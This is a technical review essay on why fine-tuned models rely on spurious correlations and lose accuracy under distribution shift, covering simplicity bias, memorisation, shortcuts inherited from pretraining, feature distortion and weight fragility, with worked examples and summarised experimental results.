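Suppose waterbirds ($y=+1$) and landbirds ($y=-1$) are equally common. The background $b$ is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land, and it agrees with the bird in 95% of the training images. The model's reading of the bird itself, $c$, is right 90% of the time, because some birds are small or half hidden. Assume also that the two cues are conditionally independent, meaning that for a given type of bird, the background has no effect on how often the model misreads it. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the two answers are then a sum:

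$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1 \mid b,c)}{P(y=-1 \mid b,c)} = b\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} + c\,\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} = 2.94\,b + 2.20\,c.$$

These weights give the lowest possible average loss (for the usual log loss), so training moves towards them. When the cues disagree, the background outweighs the bird. The classifier therefore gets every image right where the background matches the bird and 0% right where it doesn't, even though the bird cue alone would give the correct answer for 90% of those mismatched images. Its average accuracy is 95%, compared with 90% if it had used only the bird.

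If the model reads the bird correctly 97% of the time, the bird's weight rises to $\ln(0.97/0.03) = 3.48$ and exceeds the background's. The classifier now follows the bird and is 97% accurate on either background. This seven-point gain in reading the core feature raises accuracy on the mismatched birds from 0% to 97%. The classifier follows the background as long as the background disagrees with the bird less often than the model misreads the bird. More counterexamples can also make the classifier follow the bird. If the background agreed with the bird only 85% of the time, the background's weight would be 1.73, which is lower than the bird's weight even when the model reads the bird correctly only 90% of the time.

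The background keeps its weight of 2.94 even when the bird cue outweighs it. If the model reads the bird correctly 97% of the time, the average loss is 0.135 for a classifier that uses only the bird and 0.062 for one that uses both cues, because the second is very confident when the cues agree and only 63% confident when they disagree. Some use of the background therefore lowers the training loss until the model reads the bird perfectly. In real images both cues also vary in strength, which helps explain why worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is usually well above zero.

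### How easily pretrained features expose each cue

How well a fine-tuned model extracts the core feature depends partly on its pretraining. Simple classifiers trained on BERT's features can recover who did what to whom in a sentence more than 90% of the time, yet a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI fails the HANS examples that depend on this information.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues tested whether models rely on a shortcut because the core feature, though present, is harder to extract (*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, 2021). They measured extractability by minimum description length (MDL), which Voita and Titov had applied to probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). A classifier learns to detect a feature from a small block of labelled examples, and the researchers count the bits needed to encode the next block's labels given the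 classifier's predictions. They then add that block to the training data and repeat. The total is low if a few examples are enough to learn the feature. Relative extractability is the spurious feature's MDL divided by the core feature's, so a higher value means the core feature is easier to extract relative to the spurious one.

In their first experiment, a small network trained from scratch classified sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always whether the sequence contained a 2. When the core feature was whether it contained a 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network learned the right rule from 200 counterexamples among 200,000 training sequences. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers were equal, a feature with an MDL about a thousand times that of the spurious one, the network still made many errors even when counterexamples were a large part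 of the data.

They then fine-tuned pretrained language models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 pairs of core and spurious features. In one pair, the core feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has only the spurious one, so it is a counterexample. The training sets had 2,000 sentences, and the share of counterexamples ranged from none to half.

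For each pair, Lovering and colleagues recorded the lowest share of counterexamples at which the model was almost perfect (an F-score above 0.99). The easier the core feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. For some pairs where the core feature was easier to extract, T5 learned the right rule without any counterexamples. BERT and T5 could learn every core feature when no shortcut was available, so a failure in the main experiment did not mean the information was missing.

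As Lovering and colleagues acknowledge, the correlation does not show that extractability causes reliance. Testing that would require making a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning and seeing whether the model then needs fewer counterexamples. The pattern may extend beyond supervised fine-tuning, since *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same bias under reinforcement learning.

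### How many counterexamples the data hold

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) looked for counterexamples in real training data. In 727 of MNLI's roughly 393,000 sentence pairs (0.2%), every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the hypothesis doesn't follow. A pretrained model can learn from these few pairs. After fine-tuning, BERT scored 62.5% on HANS and the larger RoBERTa scored 77.1%, while a model with BERT's architecture trained from random weights scored 49.9%, no better than guessing.

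To test whether the counterexamples were responsible, Tu and colleagues removed training pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise, starting with those whose hypotheses had the most words in common with the premise. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples made little difference. Pretraining had helped the models generalise from rare counterexamples, but they still needed those examples. Tu and colleagues removed about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with full overlap, so pairs with partial overlap probably help too.

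Models learn less from some counterexamples than from others. Quora Question Pairs, a paraphrase-detection dataset of 364,000 pairs, contains 247 pairs that use exactly the same words but differ in meaning. On a challenge set of such pairs, the fine-tuned BERT scored 36.1%, while the version trained from random weights scored 40.6%. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples of each kind of challenge data, all of them quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on the paraphrase set, whose sentences are more than twice as long. This fits Lovering and colleagues' result that models need more counterexamples when the core feature is harder.

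Models take longer to learn from the rare training examples that contradict a spurious feature. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs (passes through the data), while its accuracy on HANS, which tests for reliance on spurious features, kept rising until about the tenth. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT for three epochs, so some of the failures they found may reflect short training. A developer who stops training when the ordinary validation score stops improving may stop too early for the rare examples to have their full effect.

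### Simplicity bias

The two-cue example assumes that training finds the best weights. Gradient descent gets there gradually, and it learns easy features first. In logistic regression, each example pulls on the weights in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. At the start $p$ is 0.5 for every image. Now suppose the model has learned the background, with its weight of 2.94, but nothing about the bird. The matching images have $p = 0.95$ and barely pull any more, while the mismatched ones still pull strongly but are only 5% of the data. The average of $1-p$ is now

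$$0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095,$$

so the pull towards the core feature has fallen by 81%. This simple model would still reach the best weights eventually, but fine-tuning often stops after a few epochs.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient training to find simple rules. It is one common explanation of why neural networks generalise well, but Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed that it can be extreme. They defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. In one experiment, they put a handwritten 0 above every photo of a car and a handwritten 1 above every photo of a truck, so either the digit or the photo was enough to classify the image. When they shuffled the photos in the test set, the network's AUC stayed at 1.0. When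 they shuffled the digits, it fell to 0.5, which is chance level, so the network had learned nothing usable about cars and trucks.

Shah and colleagues built a synthetic dataset with a simple feature that was 95% accurate and several complex features that were each 100% accurate. The network still used only the simple feature. The two-cue example implies that it should have used the perfect features, since the best classifier would. So an ideal weighing of the evidence cannot fully explain what networks learn, and the order in which they learn features also matters.

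These experiments used networks trained from scratch, and mostly artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations relied on semi-synthetic datasets because features are hard to define in natural ones. They prove that simplicity bias exists in networks with one hidden layer. In *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, Deng, Yang and colleagues analyse a small convolutional network and trace its reliance on spurious features to unbalanced groups and to how easy those features are to learn. In a fine-tuned model, whether a feature is easy to learn depends on the pretrained features, so pretraining can make a rule about grammar as easy to learn as a rule about single words. Even without a shortcut, simplicity bias can increase the accuracy gap between groups in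 balanced data if one group is harder for the model to classify, according to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022).

### Memorising the exceptions

A large network can fit training images that contradict a spurious correlation without learning the core feature. The ResNet-50 that made no errors on its Waterbirds training images but many on its worst test group had apparently memorised many of these exceptions using details specific to each image.

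In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied how reliance on spurious features depends on model size. They gave each group equal total weight in the training loss, which ought to discourage shortcuts. One task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos in which few of the blond people are men. The smallest network could not fit all the training data, and its worst-group accuracy was 74.4%. Networks large enough to fit all the data had worst-group accuracy below 40%, although their average accuracy was higher. On Waterbirds, they froze a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained classifiers of different sizes on random combinations of its features. The best small classifier used 90 combinations and scored 73.4% on the worst group, while those that fitted every training image scored 57.6%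 at best.

They attribute this to training's tendency to find the solution that memorises the fewest examples. In 1,000 images from the two-cue example, a classifier that uses only the background has to memorise 50 exceptions. One that uses only the bird has to memorise the images it misreads, which is 100 images at 90% accuracy and 30 at 97%. Training therefore favours the background when the bird classifier is 90% accurate and the bird when it is 97% accurate, which matches the log-odds result.

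Sagawa and colleagues make this precise for a linear classifier whose inputs include many random noise values. Each example's noise is nearly unrelated to that of every other example, so the classifier can memorise an example by putting weight on its noise, with almost no effect on other predictions. Each memorised example adds a similar amount to the squared size of the weights, $\|w\|^2$. If gradient descent on the logistic loss runs for long enough, it approaches the direction of the smallest weights that classify every training example correctly by a fixed margin. Under the conditions of their theorem, with high probability, some classifier that ignores the core feature satisfies the first bound below, and all classifiers that ignore the spurious feature satisfy the second:

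$$\|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $n_{\min}$ is the number of counterexamples, $n$ is the size of the training set, $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise, and the $\gamma$s are positive constants. The weights needed to fit the training data using the shortcut grow with the number of counterexamples, while those needed using the core feature grow with the size of the whole dataset. Making rare groups count more in the loss makes no difference in the end, because the smallest weights that separate the training data don't depend on how much each example counts.

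The theorem assumes extreme conditions, with a very clean spurious feature and at most one counterexample in about 2,000 examples. But in simulations the effect also appeared when 10% of the data were counterexamples, and it disappeared when half were. As a further test, Sagawa and colleagues discarded examples from the larger groups until all groups were the same size, so that the shortcut failed on a larger share of the training data. On CelebA this left 3.4% of the training data, and a large network trained on it reached 84.9% accuracy on its worst group.

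Tu and colleagues found that larger pretrained language models did better on HANS. This can be consistent with the opposite result that Sagawa and colleagues found on Waterbirds, because they enlarged only the classifier and kept the pretrained features fixed. That increased its capacity to memorise without improving the features it used. A larger pretrained model usually has better features as well, so it identifies the core feature more reliably and has fewer examples to memorise.

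Longer training also has mixed effects. BERT's accuracy on the new counterexamples in HANS kept rising as it fitted the counterexamples in its training data. But *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), which covers four vision and language benchmarks, found that the gains in worst-group accuracy from two common ways of balancing classes can disappear as training continues.

### Shortcuts inherited from pretraining

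A fine-tuned model can also rely on a cue that its fine-tuning data never contained. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a yellow square to some of the dog photos in ImageNet, pretrained a ResNet-18 on the result, and adapted it to other datasets without any squares. Adding the square to a test image then often made the adapted model misclassify it. The effect was weaker with full fine-tuning than with linear probing, and its size in the adapted model did not depend on how many pretraining images had the square. Other architectures also inherited the cue under linear probing, but most resisted it better under full fine-tuning.

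They also tested natural cues. In one experiment, they pretrained a model to tell dogs from cats on photos where people often appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. Even after they fine-tuned it on 970 photos without people, the presence of a person strongly affected its predictions. In another, they used ordinary ImageNet models, which tend to predict "chain-link fence" when an image contains a chain-like pattern. They fine-tuned these models on CIFAR-10, which has no fence class, and then laid the pattern over the test images. The models' predictions shifted heavily towards one class, while those of models trained only on CIFAR-10 did not. This shows that the fine-tuned models inherited a sensitivity to the pattern, but few CIFAR-10 images contain it, so the effect on accuracy may be small in practice.

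A short calculation shows how a cue can survive. Roh, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LEVI*, state it as a lemma, which they credit to Xue, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing*. Take a linear model with prediction $\hat y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is the spurious feature, and suppose pretraining has left $w_1$ at some value other than zero. In clean fine-tuning data the cue is absent, so $x_1 = 0$ in every example. The gradient of the squared loss with respect to $w_1$ is

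$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_1}(\hat y - y)^2 = 2(\hat y - y)\,x_1 = 0,$$

so fine-tuning never changes $w_1$. When the cue reappears after deployment, the model uses it as before. More generally, gradient descent on a linear model can change the weights only along combinations of the inputs it has seen. If there are fewer examples than weights, some directions always keep their pretrained values.

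Roh and colleagues give an example with five features, of which the first and last are spurious. The correct weights are $[0,1,1,1,0]$. Pretraining gives $[1,1,1,0,0]$, which uses the first spurious feature. The fine-tuning data contain only the last three features, and fine-tuning gives $[1,1,1,1,1]$, which uses both spurious ones. Training from scratch on the same data gives $[0,0,1,1,1]$. On four test points where the spurious features are unrelated to the label, the fine-tuned model has an average error of 2, while the other two models each have an average error of 1. Fine-tuning kept the pretrained weights on the first two features, so it preserved the spurious first feature but also the useful second one, which training from scratch could not learn.

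The lemma is exact only for a linear model. In a deep network the features share weights, so changing one feature can change another. Weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, also reduces $w_1$, but fine-tuning is usually too short for this to matter. With the settings of the dog-and-cat experiment, it would shrink such a weight by well under 0.1%.

### Can fine-tuning data override an inherited shortcut?

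In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic than Salman and colleagues. They pretrained one ResNet-50 to tell men from women in CelebA and three others on attributes such as wearing a hat. They then fully fine-tuned each model to recognise 11 further attributes, with 1,024 images per attribute. They measured bias as the gap between women and men in the false positive rate, which is how often a model reports the attribute when it is absent. The model pretrained on gender was more biased than all three others for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags, but not for the other seven attributes.

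Inherited bias was more likely when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data and when gender was easier to learn than the attribute. The second condition resembles Lovering and colleagues' relative extractability. With enough images, the difference between the model pretrained on gender and a comparison model disappeared, at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for eye bags.

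Wang and Russakovsky also reduced the bias by changing the fine-tuning data. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags. A model pretrained on unlabelled photos and fine-tuned on data with the same proportion had an AUC of 0.88 and a gap of 46 points between the false positive rates. Raising the share to 30% in the fine-tuning data cut the gap to 27 points without changing the AUC. At 40%, the gap fell to 5 points and the AUC to 0.85.

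Salman and colleagues, however, found a case where balanced fine-tuning data did not remove the bias. They pretrained a model to judge age from faces that were mostly of old men and young women, then fine-tuned it on 10,000 faces with equal numbers of old and young men and women. The fine-tuned model remained more sensitive to gender than a model whose pretraining data was balanced.

| Inherited cue | Fine-tuning data | After linear probing | After full fine-tuning | Source |
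|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | No squares | Persists | Persists, but weaker | Salman and colleagues |
| Yellow square | Squares spread evenly over all classes | Partly persists | Removed | Salman and colleagues |
| People beside dogs | No people | Persists | Persists | Salman and colleagues |
| Gender as a sign of age | Gender and age balanced | Persists | Persists | Salman and colleagues |
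| Gender as a sign of other attributes | 1,024 images, natural correlation | Not tested | Persists for 4 of 11 attributes | Wang and Russakovsky |

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. That fits the experiment with evenly spread squares, but not the one on age, where the bias survived full fine-tuning on more images than Wang and Russakovsky needed for eye bags. The experiments also differ in what the models learned first. Salman and colleagues' model had already learned to use gender to judge age, the same task it was fine-tuned on, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's had learned to recognise gender and then moved to a new task. An existing link between a cue and an answer may be harder to remove than a feature that is merely available, though neither group tested this directly. The two groups also addressed slightly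 different questions, since a bias can shrink a great deal and still be larger than in a model pretrained without it.

Whether a fine-tuned model keeps an inherited shortcut seems to depend mostly on whether the fine-tuning data contain the cue. Data without the cue provide little or no training signal to change how the model uses it. If the cue appears equally often with every answer, relying on it increases the loss, and full fine-tuning can then change the features as well as the head. A developer who suspects an inherited shortcut should therefore keep images that contain the cue and balance them across the answers, because deleting them all would leave the shortcut in place.

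## Why can fine-tuning lower accuracy on unfamiliar data?

Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning often does harm on unfamiliar data, even though it can leave inherited features, such as shortcuts, in place. Across ten distribution shifts, full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy than linear probing on in-distribution data (85% against 83%) but lower accuracy on out-of-distribution data (59% against 66%). They attribute the loss to feature distortion, in which fine-tuning changes some features but not others, and a single head has to work with both.

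### Full fine-tuning against linear probing

Kumar and colleagues chose the training settings by in-distribution accuracy and used the shifted data only for testing. The table gives accuracy on the shifted data.

| Fine-tuning data | Shifted test data | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 79.7% | 55.5% |
| Living-17 (animals) | Other subtypes, such as polar bears instead of black bears | 82.2% | 77.8% |
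| Entity-30 (broad categories) | Other subtypes | 63.2% | 60.7% |
| Satellite images of North America | Africa and Europe | 36.6% | 32.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL | 85.1% | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (a re-creation of the test set) | 82.7% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 69.7% | 71.5% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 70.6% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 46.4% | 40.5% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 45.7% | 27.8% |

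Full fine-tuning did better only on the two test sets that closely copy the original data. Most of the seven-point average gap comes from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and the average gap over the other seven shifts is only 1.2 points. On DomainNet, full fine-tuning was also less accurate in-distribution (84.5% against 89.4%), so it didn't trade accuracy on unfamiliar data for accuracy on familiar data. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the DomainNet training set of about 20,000 images may have been too small.

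### How fine-tuning distorts features

Consider a network with two linear layers, the features $Bx$ and the head $v$, whose prediction is $v^\top Bx$. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ holds the answers, the squared loss and its gradient for the features are

$$\hat L = \|XB^\top v - Y\|^2, \qquad \nabla_B \hat L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X.$$

If the training data lack a direction $u$, then $Xu = 0$, so the gradient in that direction, $(\nabla_B \hat L)\,u$, is also zero. Training therefore changes the features of the training inputs but not $Bu$, the features of an input that points along $u$.

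A minimal example has two input numbers and one feature. The correct output is $y = x_1 + x_2$, and the model predicts $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$, where $v$ is the head. Pretraining has already produced the correct feature, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so the model only needs to learn $v = 1$. The head starts at 0, and every training input is $(1, 0)$, for which the correct output is 1.

Linear probing raises $v$ to 1 and is then exact for every input. Full fine-tuning lowers the same loss, $(vb_1 - 1)^2$, by changing $v$ and $b_1$ together. With very small steps (gradient flow), the weights follow

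$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -2(vb_1 - 1)\,b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = -2(vb_1 - 1)\,v, \qquad \frac{db_2}{dt} = 0.$$

Multiplying the first equation by $v$ and the second by $b_1$ makes their right-hand sides equal, so $v^2 - b_1^2$ never changes. It starts at $-1$. Training ends when $vb_1 = 1$, and substituting $b_1 = 1/v$ gives

$$v^4 + v^2 - 1 = 0, \qquad v^2 = \frac{\sqrt5 - 1}{2} \approx 0.618.$$

So $v \approx 0.786$ and $b_1 \approx 1.272$. The model fits the training data perfectly, but for the input $(0, 1)$ it predicts 0.786 when the correct output is 1. The head $v$ stopped short of 1 because the growth in $b_1$ also helped fit the training data, while $b_2$ did not change. Stopping training earlier would not help, since the prediction for $(0, 1)$ equals $v$ throughout training and climbs from 0 to 0.786.

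The size of the error depends on the starting weights. If the head starts at 1, fine-tuning doesn't change the weights and there is no error. If it starts at 2, the final prediction for $(0, 1)$ is 1.82. The scale of the pretrained features also affects the prediction, even though it adds no information. If the head starts at 0, the final prediction is 0.97 with features of $(2, 2)$ but 0.47 with $(0.5, 0.5)$.

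Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, find that in another simple type of network, the size of the initial weights and how it differs between layers determine whether fine-tuning mostly reuses the pretrained features or changes them. In their theory, changing the features can help, because some settings let the network keep useful features and refine them. This lowers its error when the new task needs only some of what the network learned in pretraining. They measure error on the fine-tuning task itself, not under distribution shift.

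### What the theory assumes

For the general two-layer linear model, Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the out-of-distribution loss that holds at every moment of fine-tuning:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}}{\sqrt k}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2} - \epsilon\right).$$

Here $\varphi$ measures how far the initial head is from the ideal one, and $\epsilon$ is the error in the pretrained features. The cosine measures how much the pretrained features overlap with the directions missing from the training data. The number of features is $k$, the correct overall weights are $w_\star$, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest average squared size of the shifted inputs along any direction. In the example above, once the features are rescaled to unit length as the theorem requires, the bound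 is 0.24 and the actual error is 0.38.

The theorem assumes squared loss, very small steps, training data that cover only part of the input space, and shifted data that reach outside that part. It also needs good pretrained features, because a large $\epsilon$ makes the bound negative and so uninformative. As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, linear probing's out-of-distribution loss becomes negligible compared with full fine-tuning's. When the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning does better in-distribution because it can correct them.

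Kumar and colleagues checked several predictions on real networks:

- **Early stopping.** They let each method choose its stopping point and learning rate using the shifted test data, which is normally off limits. Linear probing still won on average, 67.1% to 61.3%.
- **Feature quality.** With an older pretrained model, MoCo-v1, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on the Living-17 shift, 71% to 66%. With better features, linear probing had won.
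- **Size of the shift.** On CIFAR-10.1, which is very close to CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning won by almost ten points.
- **Movement of features.** On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167.

In the last result, the shifted images' features moved less than those of the other images, as predicted, but they still moved 89% as far. In the linear model, features in directions missing from the training data don't move at all. Polar bears and black bears share most of their visual properties, so training on one also changes the features of the other. The measurement therefore supports only a weak form of the theory. The results on feature quality and shift size are stronger evidence, because the theory predicted when the ranking would reverse.

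### Later tests of the theory

Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, found distortion in a nonlinear network. The task needed 21 features, and pretraining had supplied 20 of them. Linear probing could not learn the missing one, so its error never fell below a certain level. Full fine-tuning fitted the training data almost perfectly but damaged the 20 old features, and it did worse on new data from the same source.

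Starting full fine-tuning from a linear-probed head, the approach recommended under the linear theory, only delayed the damage. When a feature is missing, linear probing compensates by giving the other 20 features the wrong weights, which later training has to readjust. Damage was minimal when the head learned much faster than the features. In the example with two inputs, giving the head ten times the learning rate of the features raises the final prediction for $(0, 1)$ from 0.786 to 0.957.

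An experiment on DomainNet contradicts the original ranking. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an image model on one style of DomainNet image at a time. The model had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a set of 14 million labelled images. Among seven methods, linear probing had the lowest average accuracy on the other styles (61%) and full fine-tuning the highest (73%). These are the best scores each run reached at any point in training, so they may favour methods whose accuracy later declined. But full fine-tuning had a similar advantage in Kumar and colleagues' early-stopping check and was still less accurate than linear probing on unfamiliar data.

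The theory can explain this result if the ImageNet-21k features were not good enough for sketches and clip art. This is plausible, but nobody measured the quality of the features beforehand. Until someone can predict which features are good enough, the theory is hard to refute and of limited use for choosing a method.

Results also vary by model on the same type of data. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) covers models pretrained on electrical recordings of the brain. Full fine-tuning did worse than linear probing in 28 of 109 conditions. One model, EEGPT, lost accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions, with an average loss of 5.1 points over all 24. Another, CBraMod, gained accuracy in 19 of 25, by 5.9 points on average. The paper attributes the losses to feature distortion, but it compares only accuracies, which can't distinguish distortion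 from other kinds of damage.

### How much CLIP loses

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) compares a large CLIP model's zero-shot accuracy with its accuracy after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The comparison covers ImageNet and five datasets whose distributions differ from ImageNet's.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
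| ImageNet | 76.6% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 75.8% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 85.3% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 58.7% | 57.9% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 76.1% | 65.4% |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4% | 72.6% | 68.6% |

Full fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9.6 points on ImageNet but lowered it by an average of 4.8 points on the shifted sets. Linear probing gained 8.6 points on ImageNet and lost only 0.8 on the shifted sets. Both methods improved accuracy on one of those sets, ImageNet-V2. On the other four, full fine-tuning lost 7.6 points on average and linear probing about 2.4. Linear probing doesn't change the features, so feature distortion can't explain its losses. A head fitted to ImageNet photographs is apparently a little worse for drawings and unusual views than one made from captions.

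The losses from full fine-tuning don't fit the theory neatly either. In the linear model, distortion arises because the head starts out random or zero. Wortsman and colleagues started from CLIP's zero-shot head, which already gave 76.6% accuracy on ImageNet, yet full fine-tuning still lowered accuracy on four of the five shifted sets. The theory would predict some distortion here, because that head was some way from the best one for ImageNet and had to change. But a bad initial head cannot be the whole explanation.

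Accuracy under distribution shift can depend heavily on the learning rate. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model for ten epochs at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The resulting models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points under distribution shift. A published loss from fine-tuning CLIP therefore applies to one training recipe, and another recipe with the same ImageNet score could lose much less. The linear theory doesn't explain the effect of the learning rate, since it assumes steps so small that their size doesn't matter.

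### Larger pretraining sets and larger losses

Models pretrained on more varied data usually handle distribution shift better, but they may lose this advantage when fine-tuned. In *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on one of eight ImageNet variants, which include sketches, cartoons and corrupted photographs, and measured how its accuracy changed on the other seven. They repeated this for each variant. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, for models of the same architecture.

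| Pretraining data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (over a million images) | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| ImageNet-21k (14 million) | −5.5 | −0.3 |
| OpenAI's web images (400 million) | −38.0 | −2.0 |
| LAION-2B (2 billion) | −38.1 | −2.0 |

The two models pretrained on web images started with the highest accuracy on the shifted sets but ended below the model pretrained only on ImageNet. Another ImageNet-21k model, pretrained with less data augmentation, lost 0.1 points, so size is not the only factor.

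Hwang and colleagues ruled out several explanations. Overfitting was not the main cause, because the web-pretrained models learned the new data more slowly than the ImageNet-21k model in the table, yet their accuracy on other data collapsed early. The drop did not require unusual image styles, since fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet validation photographs had a similar effect. CLIP's training method alone was not enough to cause it, because CLIP models pretrained on 12 million and 15 million images lost 7.1 and 2.6 points, while OpenAI's version of the same architecture lost 24.1.

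A randomly initialized head cannot explain the drop in accuracy here, because every model in the table had already been trained on ImageNet and kept the head from that training. Linear probing before full fine-tuning barely helped the web-pretrained models, which still lost about 37 points.

The amount of fine-tuning data made a large difference. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION-2B model on only a few ImageNet images per class, its accuracy fell on ImageNet as well as on the shifted sets, so fine-tuning had damaged the model generally rather than trading one kind of accuracy for another. Wortsman and colleagues saw much smaller losses, perhaps because they used the full ImageNet training set.

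I suspect the training settings also contributed. The main experiments used one learning rate for every model, and a rate that suits an ImageNet model could be far too high for CLIP's weights. Hwang and colleagues report that small datasets still did damage when they varied the learning rate and the number of epochs, but they don't explain why.

### Sensitivity to changes in the weights

Work on language models suggests that longer pretraining may be a cause, because it makes a model's weights more fragile. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of the billion-parameter model OLMo-1B, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens (pieces of words) and the other on 3 trillion. The version trained on more tokens was better before fine-tuning, but over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks after fine-tuning on instructions.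 The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

Springer and colleagues added random noise to the weights of small models to study fragility apart from anything specific to fine-tuning. Noise of a fixed size did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained, and beyond some point the extra damage outweighed the benefit of further pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Adding noise doesn't involve learning a head or using training data that lacks some directions, so this mechanism is different from feature distortion, though both could operate in one model.

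In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four language models of about a billion parameters at different learning rates and compared runs that had reached the same training loss. Runs with higher learning rates had changed the models' internal features more and scored lower on six tests of general ability.

Their explanation is that doubling the size of a step roughly doubles the change to the features, but lowers the loss by less than twice as much. Suppose a step of size 1 lowers the loss by 1 unit, and a step of size 2 lowers it by 1.5. Lowering the loss by 3 units then takes three small steps, which change the features by 3 units in total, or two large steps, which change them by 4.

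Rofin and colleagues connect this to sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves around the current weights. At a sharp point, a step of a given size is more likely to overshoot. Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. In one model, SmolLM3-3B, sharpness and later forgetting both jumped when this reduction began, though Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that the link is a correlation. The final learning rate cannot be the only factor, because Springer and colleagues reduced it to zero in all their small models and still found that training on more tokens made them more fragile.

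A more direct test is to change the sharpness itself. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) continued pretraining a one-billion-parameter model for 50 billion tokens with a method that seeks flatter regions of the loss. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, this model had forgotten 31% less than one trained with the standard procedure.

The "out-of-distribution" tests in these language-model experiments cover abilities unrelated to the fine-tuning task, such as common-sense reasoning for a model fine-tuned on instructions, whereas Kumar and colleagues tested the same task on different images. No one has yet shown that sharpness explains the collapse of the web-pretrained models in ImageNet-RIB. A direct test would be to pretrain CLIP on the same web images with and without the flattening method, and then fine-tune both versions on a small dataset.

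## Which remedies for spurious correlations have held up?

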